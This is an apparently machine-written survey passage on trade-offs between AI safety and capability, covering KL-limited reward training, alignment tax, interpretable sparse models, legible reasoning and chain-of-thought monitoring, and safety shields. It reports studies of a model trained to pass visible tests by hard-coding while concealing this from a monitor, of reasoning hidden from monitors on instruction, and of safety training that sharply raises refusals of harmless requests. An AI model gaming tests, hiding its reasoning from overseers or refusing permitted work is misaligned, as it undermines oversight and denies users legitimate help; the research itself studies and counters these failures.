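Developers usually score answers with a *reward model*, a program that learns from human judgements which answers are better. They then train the language model to earn higher scores without changing too much. They measure the change with the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. Developers limit it in the hope that the model will keep its other abilities.

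Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out the largest possible gain in average reward for any given drift. They start from an objective that many training methods share, the average reward minus λ (lambda) times the KL divergence. Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier of a limit on drift. The best model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Compared with the original model,

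gain in average reward = λ × [KL(new‖old) + KL(old‖new)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*. Its first term is an average over the new model's answers and its second is an average over the old model's, and the two terms usually differ. The formula follows from the multiplication rule, under which an answer's reward equals a constant plus λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If we average this reward over each model's answers and subtract the old model's average from the new model's, the constant cancels and we get the formula.

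Suppose a model gives a safe answer half the time, safe answers have a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0, and λ, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1. The best model multiplies the probability of the safe answer by e, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It is safe 73.1% of the time, a gain of 0.231. This gain equals the sum of the two KL divergences between the models, KL(new‖old) at 0.111 and KL(old‖new) at 0.120. With λ at 0.2, the model is safe 99.3% of the time and its drift from the original, KL(new‖old), is 0.653. The first 0.111 of drift therefore adds 23 percentage points of safety, and the next 0.542 adds only 26. Making the model safe every time takes a drift of 0.69. It would take 0.01 if the original were already safe 99% of the time, and 4.6 if it were safe only 1% of the time.

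With only two possible answers, every method that reaches 73.1% causes the same drift, but with more answers a method can cause more drift than necessary. Suppose the original model has two safe answers, each with a probability of 25%. The best method raises both to about 36.6%. A method that raised only one of them, to 48.1%, would make the model equally safe but with a drift of 0.148 instead of 0.111. At that higher drift, the best method would make the model safe 76.5% of the time.

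Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods with the limit, using Zephyr-7B, a small language model from 2023, and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning that raise the probability of answers with high scores. DPO learns directly from pairs of answers that people have ranked. *Best-of-N* generates N answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score, without retraining the model. The gains below are in the reward model's own units and are the highest that each method reached with a drift of at most 9.14.

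| Method | Gain in safety reward | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% |

The training methods could therefore make this model considerably safer without more drift. Best-of-N almost reaches the limit, but at the top of its range it has to generate nearly 10,000 answers to each question, which takes far too much computation for a public chatbot.

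Its near-perfect result is also partly due to how the limit was estimated. The researchers reweighted 10,000 answers from the original model. When λ is very small, nearly all the weight goes to the best of these answers, so the estimate almost equals the result of best-of-10,000. The true limit at high drift may be higher, because the model may be able to produce better answers that are too rare to appear in the sample. At lower drift the estimate is more reliable, and about 1,000 answers per question are enough. A developer can therefore calculate what safety training could achieve before starting it.

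All of this assumes that the reward model is accurate. Suppose the original model gives a safe answer 50% of the time and an openly harmful one 49% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases, it begins with a refusal and then gives the harmful instructions. The reward model wrongly scores these disguised answers at 2, while it correctly scores safe answers at 1 and openly harmful ones at 0. Training with λ = 1 makes the language model safe 71% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the disguised answers become the most common, and the model is safe only 25% of the time, half as often as before training.

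Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the effect of such errors can grow exponentially as λ falls. Averaging several reward models removes the errors they make independently, but not the ones they share. The researchers also point out that developers may collect human judgements that compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. Such data don't determine how a refusal should score against a helpful answer, yet how often the model refuses depends largely on that comparison.

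### Whether drift measures lost ability

The frontier relates a safety score to drift. It would also relate safety to usefulness if drift measured lost ability well, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

*TMS* (2026) proves that if the drift on a set of questions is D, the average score on those questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most √(2D). A drift of 0.01 therefore limits the change to about 14 percentage points, but with a drift of 0.5 or more, any change is possible. The guarantee covers only the questions on which the developer measures the drift. A model that used to explain how to build bombs and now refuses has drifted a long way on those requests, but it may still answer every mathematics question as before.

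Drift sometimes predicts forgetting well in experiments. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that drift on a new task reliably predicts how much a model forgets, whether it learns by reinforcement or by imitating examples. In *GFT* (2026), imitation caused the most drift and the most forgetting. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) finds a moderate correlation between drift and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another. It has only six measurements for each combination of model and task.

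A single figure for drift also can't show which ability has changed. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained a model on the same four tasks with two methods. One lowered its general knowledge score from 77.5 to 73.8 and raised its instruction-following score from 79.7 to 81.9. The other, GRPO, raised general knowledge to 78.3 and lowered instruction following to 78.4. *CapTrack* (2026) points out that some changes aren't losses, since their value depends on what people use the model for. A developer who wants to know what a model has lost through safety training should therefore test the abilities that matter to its users.

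### Advice that attackers can read too

A model may also have to be less useful because it doesn't know who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for strategies to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they instead wrote that they feared a coworker would do this to them, it described the tactics to expect, though a bully could have sent the same message.

They ask whether a very capable AI could avoid this by finding advice that helps only the target. In their basic model, a defender and an attacker act at the same time, and whatever one gains the other loses. Suppose a guard can protect one of two warehouses, which hold goods worth 1 and 3, and a thief can raid one. The guard's best strategy is to protect the more valuable warehouse three-quarters of the time, so that the thief expects 0.75 from raiding either. The thief's best strategy is to raid the less valuable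 warehouse three-quarters of the time, which gives him 0.75 on average whatever the guard does.

The key lemma is that in almost all games of this kind, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can easily find the attacker's. The first step is to check which actions the defender uses and which attacks do best against them. The second is to solve linear equations for the mix of those attacks that makes those actions all give her the same result. For instance, the thief raids the cheap warehouse with probability q, where q = 3(1 − q), so q = 3/4.

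Public advice that gives the defender her best strategy in every game therefore also gives the attacker his best strategy, provided he can read the advice and solve such equations.

This version of the theorem may matter little in practice, because many attackers wouldn't need the advice. These games are linear programs, which ordinary software can solve unless they are enormous. The conflict is more realistic in the NP-hard game about dividing resources between two targets. "Harm" here means only that the attacker learns his best strategy, so the defender may still benefit from public advice. A guard who follows the advice loses at most 0.75 on average, even if the thief has read it too, while a guard who always protected the valuable warehouse would lose 1 to a thief who noticed.

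Mattsson and colleagues measure the loss more directly in games where the AI has information the players lack. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a defender and an attacker each search one. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player expects 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she expects 3/4, because the attacker searches the wrong place half the time. If it tells both, they share the treasure and she gets 1/2, so making the advice public removes its whole benefit to her.

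Partial disclosure can avoid the conflict. In one example, a defender and an attacker face four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice matters in two of them, and only the attacker's matters in the other two. Whoever's choice matters wins by choosing correctly. If neither knows the situation, the defender wins half the time. If an AI always announces it to both, she still wins half the time, because she wins her two situations and loses the attacker's two. But if the AI announces the situation only when her choice matters, she wins all of those cases and half of the rest, or 3/4 overall. The attacker hears these announcements too, but can't use them because his choice doesn't matter in those situations.

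For the coworker, the closest equivalent is advice to keep brief notes and talk to a trusted manager, which helps a target of bullying more than it helps a bully. Such advice may not always exist, and finding the best partial disclosure can be NP-hard.

Mattsson and colleagues assume that the conflict is zero-sum mainly because this lets them define help and harm precisely, but few real conflicts are. Without this assumption, public advice can do more good or more harm. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. He makes a minor attack, and she gets a payoff of 2. If an AI then publicly proves that she is strong, the attacker leaves her alone and both do better than before. But if the AI stays silent, he concludes that she is weak and makes a major attack, which gives her −10. With the AI, her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Many requests,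 such as help with a spreadsheet, involve no opponent, so the theorem doesn't limit how useful a model can be for them.

The other crucial assumption is that the AI can't tell attackers from defenders. It could ask questions that a real defender would find easier to answer, look at a user's earlier conversations, or encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. Attackers can respond by inventing experiences or behaving well for several conversations, so these methods work only if the AI can verify something or if defenders are hard to imitate. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that if a request contains no information about the user's intentions and authority, training can only teach a model to react to superficial signs of them.

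However, even an unreliable check can be useful. Suppose that out of a hundred users, 99 are defenders and one is an attacker, and that an answer does 1 unit of good when given to a defender and 200 units of harm when given to an attacker. Answering all hundred does a net 101 units of harm. If a follow-up question turns away 90% of attackers and 10% of defenders, answering the rest does a net 69 or so units of good on average.

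### The measured loss of ability

Mathematics questions rarely look like requests for help with a crime, so safety training shouldn't have to make a model worse at them. A developer could take the model as it was before safety training and put a filter in front of it, which would refuse harmful requests and pass on the rest. The system would then answer every mathematics question as before, unless the filter wrongly refused it.

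Safety training often lowers a model's scores on tests of ability, a loss researchers call the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. After training on 1,000 examples of short refusals, it did so for only 0.8%, but its average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 32.5. When the refusals included longer reasoning instead, its score fell only to 56.3, but it still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage.

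One of their own results suggests that the lost ability isn't simply a consequence of making a model safer. When they trained another model, LIMO, on the longer refusals, its science score fell from 49.5 to 41.4, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same short refusals but limited how training could change the model. A language model contains large tables of numbers called weights. Ordinary training can change all 25 million entries of a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns independently. Xue and Mirzasoleiman required the change to such a table to be the product of two lists of 5,000 numbers, which leaves only 10,000 numbers to choose. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this made the answers about as safe as ordinary training did. Reasoning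 stayed close to its original level, dropping slightly in some tests and improving in others. Most of the reasoning loss under ordinary training was therefore avoidable for these models, although the researchers didn't test attempts to trick the models into answering.

Their theory predicts that the method works when safety requires only a simple change and the ability being preserved is complex. It worked much less well at preserving a model's ability to follow instructions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. After two stages of safety training, one model's instruction-following score fell from 64.3 to 51.9 with ordinary training and to 29.4 with restricted changes of this kind.

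Sun, Zhang and colleagues kept the score at 64.0 with another method, *gradient projection*. It uses a few hundred general examples to estimate which changes to the weights would affect the model's other abilities, and removes those changes from each safety update. The model became about as safe as with ordinary training, but its general knowledge score fell from 73.5 to 70.6, compared with 72.1 after ordinary training. The method protects only the abilities that the examples represent, and only approximately, because the calculation is accurate only for small steps. It avoids some loss of ability but needs more computation. In one comparison, it increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

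The most complete attempt so far, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), combines a similar projection with mathematics and coding exercises during safety training. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model's safety score on adversarial prompts from 56 to 100, while the average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge went from 73.4 to 73.8. Within that average, general knowledge fell from 67.7 to 64.6, and the gain on one mathematics test was one extra correct answer out of thirty. In a 671-billion-parameter model, general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

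Developers can also act earlier, by changing the text from which a model first learns. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added examples to this text and reports only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

The largest remaining loss in the *SAVeR²* experiments is that the model refuses more harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7% of the harmless test requests, many of which look harmful. After safety training, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, while the model's average safety score fell only from 99 to 96. Better training may reduce false refusals further, since people can often tell that these requests are harmless. But if an honest user and an attacker would send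 exactly the same message, training on messages can't teach the model to tell them apart, and the developer has to decide whether it should answer both.

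## What readable circuits and readable reasoning cost language models

Developers can try to make a language model readable by building it so that people can follow its internal calculations, or by training it to write out reasoning that people can check. Models with readable calculations have so far needed a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary models. Training models to write checkable reasoning originally made them much less accurate, but newer methods seem to avoid most of that loss. It is harder to make sure that the written reasoning produced the answer.

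### Models with few connections

A language model contains many *neurons*, units that each combine a list of numbers into one. Numbers called *weights* set how strongly each neuron affects the next. In an ordinary, or *dense*, model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so even a simple task can involve a large part of the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, kept the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

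They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, meaning the fewest units that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, which suggests that the model relies on it.

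The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the model finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so the researchers expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model leave out a bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Reading a circuit can therefore reveal a failure that ordinary tests might miss. But interpreting each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team did this for only three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple.

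If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Sparsity therefore moves a model along a Pareto frontier between ability and interpretability. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, moving the frontier outwards, because training can select from more possible connections and each neuron needs fewer of them. With a million connections, going from 10,000 neurons to 100,000 reduces the average from 100 connections per neuron to ten.

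Readable circuits mainly require more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of the same ability, both for training and for use. Better training methods could reduce this, but part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On one widely used chip, the units that multiply blocks are about 16 times faster than the rest. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones. They have also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

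A developer might instead use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match the calculations of an already trained dense model. They also trained a translation between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training a sparse counterpart only for the behaviour that matters most, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining the whole model.

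Finding small circuits for 20 tasks does not show whether the rest of a sparse model is readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested weights by removing them one at a time, recording where the model's predictions changed, and having a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. One weight, for instance, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted." To pass, a rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text.

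In the strictest test, which used several samples of new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a short rule that passed. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the share was 9.6% in the sparse version and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training therefore raised the share of nonzero weights that were readable by this standard about sixfold, but most still had no short rule that passed. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter had one. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

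### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

Sparse training would waste computation if people could already read dense models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as the features from *sparse autoencoders* do. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many researchers had turned to them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which for years led most researchers to think that people couldn't read dense models.

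*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later supported the same conclusion in a dense-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each word or word fragment, in the parts of the model tested, raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, although some had several distinct roles. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

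Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated topics have the same effect in each. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of a gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

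In one image model, readability required no trade-off. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early version were easy to interpret. After engineers changed the design to improve learning, 99–100% of them were, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata presents the essay's broader argument, that networks don't pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, as a working hypothesis.

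A model with readable neurons can still be too large to follow. The strongest 7.8% of activations in the test by Tigges and colleagues amount to 320 neurons in each layer. In a 40-layer model, a reader would have to look at 12,800 neurons for every word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the number also grows with model size, based on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, keeping the rise in loss to 2.9% took 37.9% of neurons in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons.

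The neuron findings therefore weaken one argument for sparse training, that the parts of a dense model mean nothing on their own, but they don't show that a dense model has circuits with as few as nine connections. A developer who wants to know what a particular neuron does may not need a sparse model, while one who wants to trace a whole calculation might. The theorems on short and faithful explanations apply to both approaches, because even when the description of each part is readable, the full set can be far too long to read.

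### The legibility tax

A user may not care how a model works inside as long as she can check its solutions. The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Like the alignment tax, its size depends heavily on the training method.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

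The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller *verifier*, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. In each round, the verifier first learned to separate right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful prover and with incorrect ones when it played a sneaky prover. The sneaky solutions exposed weaknesses that the verifier could learn to correct in the next round.

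After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The model also solved many more problems than it had originally, but fewer than the version trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the version trained only for correct answers, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points.

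The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked well when the verifier used a thousandth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak model with poor legibility, perhaps because such a small verifier can't assess the mathematics at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people found the solutions hard to judge.

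Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by separating a model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct. Kim and Lee tried this with two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that convinces a verifier, without changing the answer. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the solver with the translator 56.9%. A single model trained with roughly Kirchner's method reached 22.3%, and the untrained model 9.6%.

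The tax fell from about 35 points to 0.1, but the system has to write every solution twice. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They point out that their single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

Even so, the result shows that a measured trade-off doesn't rule out a better one. Each experiment gives the best combination of accuracy and readability that one method reached, and another method may do better, as happened here. Ruling out a better combination would require proving a lower bound, as mathematicians have done for clustering with threshold trees. The measured trade-off also depends on how readability is measured, since counting connections, timing human judges and using a small verifier could rank the same models differently.

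### Reasoning that a monitor can use

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer or act. A person or another model can monitor this text for signs of cheating or harmful plans. The reasoning is *monitorable* to the extent that the monitor can tell from it what the model is doing and why.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, asked whether monitorability improves when developers train a model only to get correct answers. In most of their tests, they added a hint to the question and had a monitor read the reasoning to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A monitor that is right about 80% of the influenced answers and 75% of the uninfluenced ones scores 0.6.

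In two small models, the monitorability score usually rose early in training. In the first 300 steps, it rose by up to 0.17 with training on tasks that require following exact instructions, but by only 0.06 with science questions. Later gains were small, and with mathematics the score fell by 0.04. Better performance didn't reliably bring better monitorability. One model performed slightly better when it could write up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) during training instead of 4,096, but its monitorability score was 0.29 instead of 0.36. The same model lost substantial general ability when the researchers trained it only to follow instructions, one of the best kinds of training for monitorability.

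Developers can also train for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning that makes the model's answer easier to predict. Suppose a model writes several pieces of reasoning about the same question, and one leads to an answer with a probability of 0.8 after that piece but an average of 0.2 across all the pieces. That piece makes the answer four times as probable as the average, so it gets a high reward. If the answer were equally probable after every piece, the reward would be zero. The method also limits how much the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning may change, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

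They tested this on a model with 120 billion parameters after training it to reason more briefly, which saves computation but can leave out steps that a monitor needs. On a set of hard science questions, training for brevity lowered the model's monitorability score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new method recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the savings. For example, if training for brevity had cut the reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 500, the model would now write about 600. Its performance on two other tests, of general knowledge and mathematics, stayed the same or improved.

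The method can also make a badly trained model more useful. Anwar and colleagues started with a model that had learned to write programs that pass visible tests but fail hidden ones, and to conceal this from a monitor. After the new training, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%, while the share of honest programs it wrongly flagged rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on changes, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats, but it wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest programs, and only 20.7% of all programs passed the hidden tests.

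### When the text did not produce the answer

Reasoning can be easy to read and still misdescribe what the model did. Before the new training, the cheating model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. Kim and Lee's translator carries a similar risk, because they call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, even by a different route. That is enough for someone checking a mathematics problem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer, but a loan applicant who wants to know why a model refused her needs the route the model actually took.

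Anwar and colleagues measured how often passages of written reasoning affect the answer. Before their training, 41.9% of the 120-billion-parameter model's solutions to the science questions contained a passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the other solutions, the model may have reached its answer without using the text, or many steps may each have had a small effect. The training raised the figure to at most 45.5%, an increase within the margin of error.

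Xiong and colleagues also found that as monitorability rose, the models' answers drew more directly on the question and often less on the reasoning, so a model could score well even if its reasoning had little influence on its answer. They checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability score in the larger of their two models, but agreed much less consistently outside mathematics in the smaller one.

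Anwar and colleagues add that recent models can do more without writing any reasoning down. Their example is Gemini 4 Argon, a 2026 Google model that usually writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. A monitor that works well in ordinary use may therefore fail when a model is instructed to hide something.

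## Designing systems and rules within these limits

A designer who can't meet all her requirements has to relax at least one. If she relaxes the wrong one, she may give up safety or clarity and gain nothing, so she first needs to know which requirements are limiting what the system can do.

### Finding the requirement that binds

A designer can find out how much the requirements reduce the best reward by solving the problem with every requirement in place, then without each one in turn, and then without each pair. In the two-action example with a harm budget of 0.3 and a ban on randomisation, removing the budget raises the best reward by 1, while allowing randomisation raises it by only 0.3.

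Testing the removal of requirements in pairs matters because one requirement can hide the effect of another. Suppose a drone's battery keeps it within 5 km of its base, and a regulation sets the same limit. Neither a bigger battery nor a looser regulation adds customers on its own. A designer who removed only one requirement at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. With five requirements, she has 16 problems to solve: the original, five with one requirement removed, and ten with a pair removed. Larger groups of requirements can also hide each other's effects, so if no pair helps, she can start without any requirements and add them back one at a time. If the system misses its target even without requirements, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in too little data or a weak search.

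Removing a requirement shows how much reward it prevents in total, which may be a poor guide to the gain from relaxing it slightly. For example, removing the delivery robot's budget of 0.3 adds seven times as much reward as raising it to 0.4. If the regulator would agree only to the smaller change, the designer should look at the Lagrange multiplier instead.

For large systems she usually can't solve these problems exactly, so she has to train a system for each combination and compare the results. The differences may reflect the training as well as the requirements, as they did for the hospital with only 1,000 patient records. Repeating each training run and varying the amount of data helps separate the two effects.

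### What each relaxation gains and risks

| Relaxation | Possible gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower performance target | A simpler or safer policy | Worse decisions, such as the five or six extra deaths under small trees in the ventilator simulation |
| Small violations of the safety limit | Far less data when the safety slack is small, and faster computation | Harm that nobody can undo |
| An explanation with a narrower scope or some errors | A text short enough to read | Gaps or errors in the cases people ask about |
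| A less general system | One proof that covers every program in a restricted language | Loss of useful programs that are also safe |
| A policy with randomness, memory or sudden switches | More reward within the budget, or a safe route around an obstacle | Behaviour that is harder to predict |

Narrowing the scope of the explanation is often a good first step. Many people who ask for an explanation of a dangerous machine mainly want to know what stops it from hurting someone, and a designer can explain that without explaining everything else the machine does.

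### A complex policy with a shield

A designer can let a complex policy choose the actions while a separate component, the *shield*, blocks unsafe ones. The safety proof then covers only the shield, so the designer can retrain the policy without a new proof. Switching controllers and the solver that works with a translator also divide a difficult job between two parts.

However, a shield is often a table with thousands of entries, which is no easier to read than a neural network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such tables into decision trees. They start from a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state after each action. An action's risk is the probability of a violation within a set number of steps if the system takes that action and then always takes the safest one available. The shield allows an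 action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. This sorts the states into four categories:

- In a *safe* state, every action has an acceptable risk.
- In a *critical* state, some actions are acceptable and others are too risky.
- In a *dangerous* state, every action is too risky, but no violation has happened yet. The shield then allows only the least risky action.
- In an *unsafe* state, a violation has already happened.

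A single tree for the whole shield can become very large, because in each state a shield allows a set of actions, while an ordinary policy picks one. A car that can accelerate, brake, change lanes left or right, or do nothing has five actions but 32 possible sets of allowed actions. The tree has to separate any two states whose allowed sets differ, even by one action.

Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into three levels. Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and its operator asks why it may not keep its speed. The first tree gives the risk category, which is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree, which covers only the states in that branch, shows that the car must brake because the distance is under 5 metres. The third level shows that if the car kept its speed for one more step, it would be 2 metres from the obstacle, and even braking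 would then lead to a collision within two steps. When outcomes are uncertain, this level lists the most likely bad sequences until their total probability passes the threshold.

The first two levels agree with the shield in every state, so they are completely faithful explanations of it. The table gives their sizes in nodes, counting both questions and leaves.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Single tree | Risk tree | Average action tree |
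|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. In the largest task, a single tree reduces 232,216 entries to 555 nodes. Using two smaller trees instead reduces what a person reads about one decision to about 102 nodes. In three of the six tasks, the two smaller trees together are slightly larger than the single tree.

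The split also helps someone asking about one decision more than it helps an auditor checking the whole shield. A risk tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves. If twelve or more of those leaves need an action tree of average size, the full set of trees has more nodes than the single 555-node tree. The trees also depend on people to supply useful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and left a user study to future work.

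The threshold ε can also be misleading because it limits the risk of each action, not of a whole journey. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between waiting safely and taking a shortcut with a 5% chance of falling into a hole. With a threshold of 7.5%, the shield allows the shortcut every time, but a robot that keeps taking it has a 64% chance of falling in within twenty tries. Setting ε to zero, as in the driving and taxiing tasks, removes this problem. The guarantee still holds only if the model of the environment correctly represents which accidents can happen.

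The trees show why the shield blocked an action, but not how the policy chose among the remaining actions. On an empty road, every action may be safe, so a passenger can't learn from the trees why the car moved to the left lane. In this simulation, the likely reason is that the policy earns a reward for driving there, but the trees contain no information about rewards.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by estimating the future reward and future risk of each action. With these estimates, a passenger could see that the left lane offered more reward at a similar risk. The explanation is less reliable than the shield's trees because the error in estimated risk can reach about a third. In a user study, people understood the system about as well from an earlier kind of summary that lacked these estimates. The explanations may be more useful to developers. Shefin and colleagues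 used them to design attacks that made one system about 72% less safe at an attack rate of 50%, then made it safer by adding a shield and a safe backup policy.

### Rules that a system can satisfy

Like the designer, a regulator who demands explanations can set requirements that cannot all be met. Rao describes the achievable combinations for a given system as a region. A length limit k and an error limit δ lie inside it if k is at least κ(δ), the length of the shortest explanation with an error of at most δ. For the system that answers "no" to all but 1,000 of a million inputs, with no pattern in the exceptions, a limit of 1,000 bits can be met if an error of 0.1% is allowed, but not if the explanation must be exact.

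A single rule for a whole industry has to be one that every system it covers can meet. Suppose one lender's model needs a two-page explanation for an error of 1%, and another's needs fifty pages. If the rule allows ten pages and an error of 1%, only the first lender can comply. The regulator then has the three ways out of Rao's trilemma: allow longer explanations, accept more error, or require the second lender to use a simpler model.

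According to Rao, a satisfiable rule has to specify what kind of explanation counts, how much error it may contain, and a length limit that the system can meet at that level of error. He recommends setting these separately for each purpose and specifying which inputs matter for it. An applicant may need an explanation that covers only cases like her own, while an auditor may need one that covers every applicant but can accept a longer text. Rao also recommends stricter error limits for riskier uses. Since a stricter limit may require a longer explanation, regulators may also have to restrict how complex the riskiest systems can be.

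No general method can calculate κ(δ), so a regulator can't look up the boundary of the region. She can ask the company for an explanation, then check its length and compare it with the system on a random sample of cases. If the two agree on all 3,000 cases, she can be 95% confident that the explanation's error rate is below about 0.1%. But a sample can't rule out a rare, serious error, so the rule should state whether its limit applies to the average case or the worst one.

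### What the EU AI Act requires

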